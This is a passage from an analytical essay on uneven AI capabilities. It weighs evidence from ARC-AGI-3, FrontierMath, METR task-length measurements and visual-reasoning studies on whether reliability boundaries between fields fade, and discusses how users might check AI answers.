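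The best-human standard also depends on how finely one divides medicine. The system could average 97% while being right only half the time on one medical question in 25, perhaps those about rare drug combinations, and 99% of the time on the rest. On those rare combinations its answer would be no better than a coin toss, and the patient should believe the doctor. The standard also depends on which humans are available. A patient in a teaching hospital may have a specialist who outperforms the system on her disease, while a patient with no doctor nearby has nobody to compare it with.

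### The case for fading

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize measured that score with its standard harness, the software it uses to run every developer's models in the same way.

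Before the release, ARC Prize had expected AI models to need many more moves than people, even in games they could solve. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with a different harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and gave it a best score of 99.9%. The baseline is the median number of moves among members of the public who finished a level, which is a lower bar than the best available human. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

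FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from March 2026, scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). QbitAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 current problems it keeps private, so Astra apparently missed one.

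In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so errors may have held down the earlier scores. If no model could have scored on any of those 19 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 right answers would have come from about 30 sound problems, a score of about 60%. Even on that assumption, the rise to 97.6% within six months is large.

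OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which is another reason for caution. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of those that Epoch AI held back. Since Astra missed only one private problem, it must also have solved nearly all of those that Epoch AI still holds back.

These results reverse the field boundary that had the best evidence behind it. Mathematics and technical problem-solving were among the weakest areas for the models that Xie and colleagues analysed, and a listener could easily have made it a rule to distrust AI in those areas. If she still followed that rule, she would ignore the leading model on a subject where it outperforms nearly everyone she could ask. The rule might still help someone who uses a small, cheap model, so a boundary can fade years earlier for some listeners than for others.

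AI systems can also complete longer tasks than before. Mineault and colleagues report that GPT-4 completed half of the tasks that take a person 4 minutes, while Anthropic's Mythos completed half of those that take 16 hours, a 240-fold increase in task length. METR (2026), which makes these measurements, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

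*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a September review of AI systems that do research, concludes from such trends that the failures it describes are not evidence about what the next model can't do, because almost every one occurred in a model that developers have since replaced. It recommends that researchers retest each failure. The conclusion seems too strong for failures that have persisted through several generations of models, but it is right about a single failure in a single model. The review also accepts that progress could plateau.

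Where people still do better than AI, the remaining boundaries may not follow the divisions between fields. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) sets out a procedure that sends each question to an AI by default, and to a person only if the question clearly matches a pattern that favours people, such as carrying out a defined procedure carefully or judging what others would find funny or appropriate. If the difficulty lies in choosing an approach, the question goes to the AI. An accountant and a nurse both have to follow procedures carefully, so this boundary runs through both their jobs. The patterns may not apply to other AI systems, but a listener could learn to recognise them.

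### The case against

The 16-hour figure describes tasks that a model completes only half the time. A patient or a client usually needs much better odds. Mineault and colleagues describe the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t as

S(t) = 0.8^((t/t₈₀)^k),

where t₈₀ is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For models since GPT-4, k is about 0.68. For a model with a 50% length of 16 hours, t₈₀ is the three hours or so worked out earlier, and extending the curve to 99% gives a length of about two minutes. This extrapolation is rough, because the curve rests on the 50% and 80% lengths alone, but it shows how far a fixed-threshold boundary moves when the threshold rises.

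It also suggests that the boundary does fade, but late. The ratio between the 50% and 80% lengths has barely changed since GPT-4, so the 80% length has also grown about 240-fold, or roughly eight doublings in the three years or so between GPT-4 and Mythos. At that pace, new models would complete the tasks that current models complete half the time with 80% reliability in about 11 months, and with 99% reliability in about three and a half years. A listener who needs 99% reliability should therefore give little weight to what a new model can do half the time.

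The ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length is even lower for people than for AI, about 0.04, so the gap between the two lengths does not show that AI is less dependable. People who complete 90-minute tasks half the time would reach 80% only on tasks of under four minutes. Mineault and colleagues read this as a human strength, because people's success declines slowly as tasks get longer. A 2025 comparison in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* fits this reading. When AI agents and human experts had two hours for a research task, the agents scored about four times as high, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high. Stronger agents have appeared since then.

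Some weak spots have lasted through several generations of models. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted parts of a standard adult intelligence test for six older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models mostly scored above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory. All but one scored below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns.

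Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote 428 harder questions and gave them to six successive Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The newest model's odds of answering correctly were more than 50 times the oldest's, but the gains were very uneven. On a subtest of puzzles about balanced scales, the models improved much faster when the researchers described the scales in words than when they showed them in pictures. The models improved slowly at noticing what was missing from an image. OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern in visual reasoning.

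The researchers suspect that the models' design imposes a limit that more data and computing power alone may not overcome. They also allow that the models may have been trained on too little visual material, which would be easier to fix. Either way, a listener can use this boundary, because she knows before she asks whether her question depends on a picture. But it does not separate one field from another, since radiologists, architects and mechanics all ask about pictures.

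Learning from experience may be another lasting weakness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from their attempts. Astra, released two months later, quickly worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But working out one game is different from improving over many, so Astra's success doesn't settle whether the weakness will last.

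Weak spots may also reappear on harder tasks. Two days before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considers significant and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

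The fall from 97.6% to 3% is weak evidence of jaggedness. No person had solved these problems either, so by the best-human standard there is no boundary here. People expect unsolved problems to be harder than problems with known answers, so these failures are not the surprising kind that misleads users. The test also requires a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and writing one can take much more work than finding the idea. The result shows only that the fixed-threshold boundary inside mathematics has moved outwards.

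According to OpenAI's announcement of Astra, the model solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since each depends on how hard its test is. But someone who reads about the mathematics and then lets Astra operate her computer unsupervised will probably see it fail more often than she expects.

The evidence for fading also comes from tests that are easy to score. FrontierMath accepts only answers that a program can check. Mineault and colleagues had an AI model sort the 37 benchmarks that accompanied the launches of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by the most demanding ability each one tests. Nearly all fell into a middle tier of abilities, such as planning and logical reasoning, on which AI has made partial progress. Emotional intelligence, learning over a lifetime and the ability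 to change strategy hardly appeared. Developers may also tune their models to particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make its index overestimate some models.

One of the few exceptions among the 37 was ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. It required models to find unfamiliar rules, a skill at which AI has since improved quickly. This fits Mineault and colleagues' claim that progress concentrates where people measure it. If they are right, the boundaries that people have tested and published will fade first, leaving the untested ones.

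Forecasts of what will happen to the unevenness disagree less than they seem to. Gans's model of scaling predicts that errors will shrink everywhere while the relative unevenness stays the same. That would remove boundaries defined by a fixed threshold but keep those defined relative to a system's own best performance. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect scaling alone to leave some abilities behind. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on data about how people think, but they acknowledge that ordinary AI research may remove the jaggedness before their programme has much effect.

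### How long a boundary lasts

Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, so some of these changes reflect differences too small to be statistically meaningful.

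In the earlier example, a user needed almost 13 weeks to check 63 tax answers, long enough for the leading model to change about twice. If she always switched to the leader, she would never finish learning one model. If she stays with one system, what she has learned about it applies until the developer updates it. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.5 sixteen weeks after Opus 4.1.

A user's knowledge of a model's weak spots also keeps some value after an update if those weak spots carry over. If every release corrected 35% of the remaining confident mistakes, as Opus 4.5 did in Cacioli's comparison, and releases kept coming at the same interval, half of the old mistakes would be gone after about six months. A user who had spent three months learning them would have some time to benefit. At Gemma's rate of 83%, she would have to start almost from scratch. Neither figure counts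 the new mistakes an update introduces.

Progress on FrontierMath suggests that newer models mostly keep what older ones could do. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's record, models had together solved 13 of the Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of these and four others. Chance could explain the two it missed, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another. Astra, for example, solved one Erdős problem in two of four tries.

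Models from the same period also seem to fail on many of the same problems. In an earlier analysis of the easier FrontierMath tiers, Epoch AI found that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run in its collection had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with a web search tool, solved 14 that no other system had. A new tool may therefore change which problems a model can solve more than a change of developer does.

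Differences between models can also shift from one skill to another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on a software test but 9.1 points apart on a reasoning test. When the leading models all score near the top of a test, it no longer helps a user choose between them. A firm that chose its model for coding one year may find the next year that the candidates differ mainly in reasoning.

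A boundary can move even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with its earlier reasoning retained and long histories compressed. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Astra's score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% with low reasoning effort to 62.7% with the maximum, and was 35.2% with none. People who use a chatbot often don't know which settings the company has chosen, so a published account of a model's abilities may describe a system that behaves differently from theirs.

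### What listeners could use instead

If field boundaries disappear or move too quickly to learn, listeners will need other ways to decide when to doubt an AI. One is its track record, which requires that the AI stay the same long enough to build one up and that someone grade its answers. When models change every few months, it may be more useful to judge the developer's record, for example by noting whether outsiders who repeat its tests get the same results.

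Published scores also need to stay stable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found five altered figures. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A score for Claude Fable 5.1, a competitor's model, fell from 87.8% to 78%. These may all have been honest corrections, but a reader who checked at the wrong time would have come away with the wrong number. Epoch AI relies less on developers by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

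Another option is to check the answer independently of the system that gave it. A check that always finds mistakes is worth making when it costs less than the chance of a mistake times the cost of that mistake. In the thought experiment, if a mistake would cost $10,000, it is worth spending up to $300 to check a medical answer but only $10 to check a physics answer. The own-best boundary therefore still matters to someone who checks answers instead of discounting them, because it determines where to spend the effort.

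Mathematics has a nearly perfect check, because a computer can verify a proof written in Lean regardless of who wrote it. But the check works only if the problem has been translated into Lean correctly. For the Erdős test, AI translated 18 of the 68 problem statements, and Epoch AI, whose staff are not Lean experts, is still looking for specialists to review them. Lean proofs can also be enormous. An OpenAI model settled one Erdős conjecture in 18 pages, and the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines. Most questions a patient would ask can't be checked this way, so she would have to rely on a laboratory test, a source she can read for herself, or another person.

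She could also ask a second system and take any disagreement as a warning. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* recommends combining the strengths of different models to smooth out their unevenness. This works only if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose a second system is also right 97% of the time in medicine. If its errors are independent of the first system's, the two are right 99.9% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question. But if both are wrong on the same 2.5% of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 0.5%, their agreement raises the chance of being right only from 97% to about 97.5%. Models that learned from similar data are probably closer to the second case, so a system with different tools, such as web search, would be a better choice than a similar chatbot from another company.

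By the same calculation, if the doctor, who is right only 90% of the time, agreed with the chatbot, the patient's confidence would rise to 99.7%. This assumes that her errors are independent of the chatbot's, so the figure would not hold if she had asked the same chatbot before answering.
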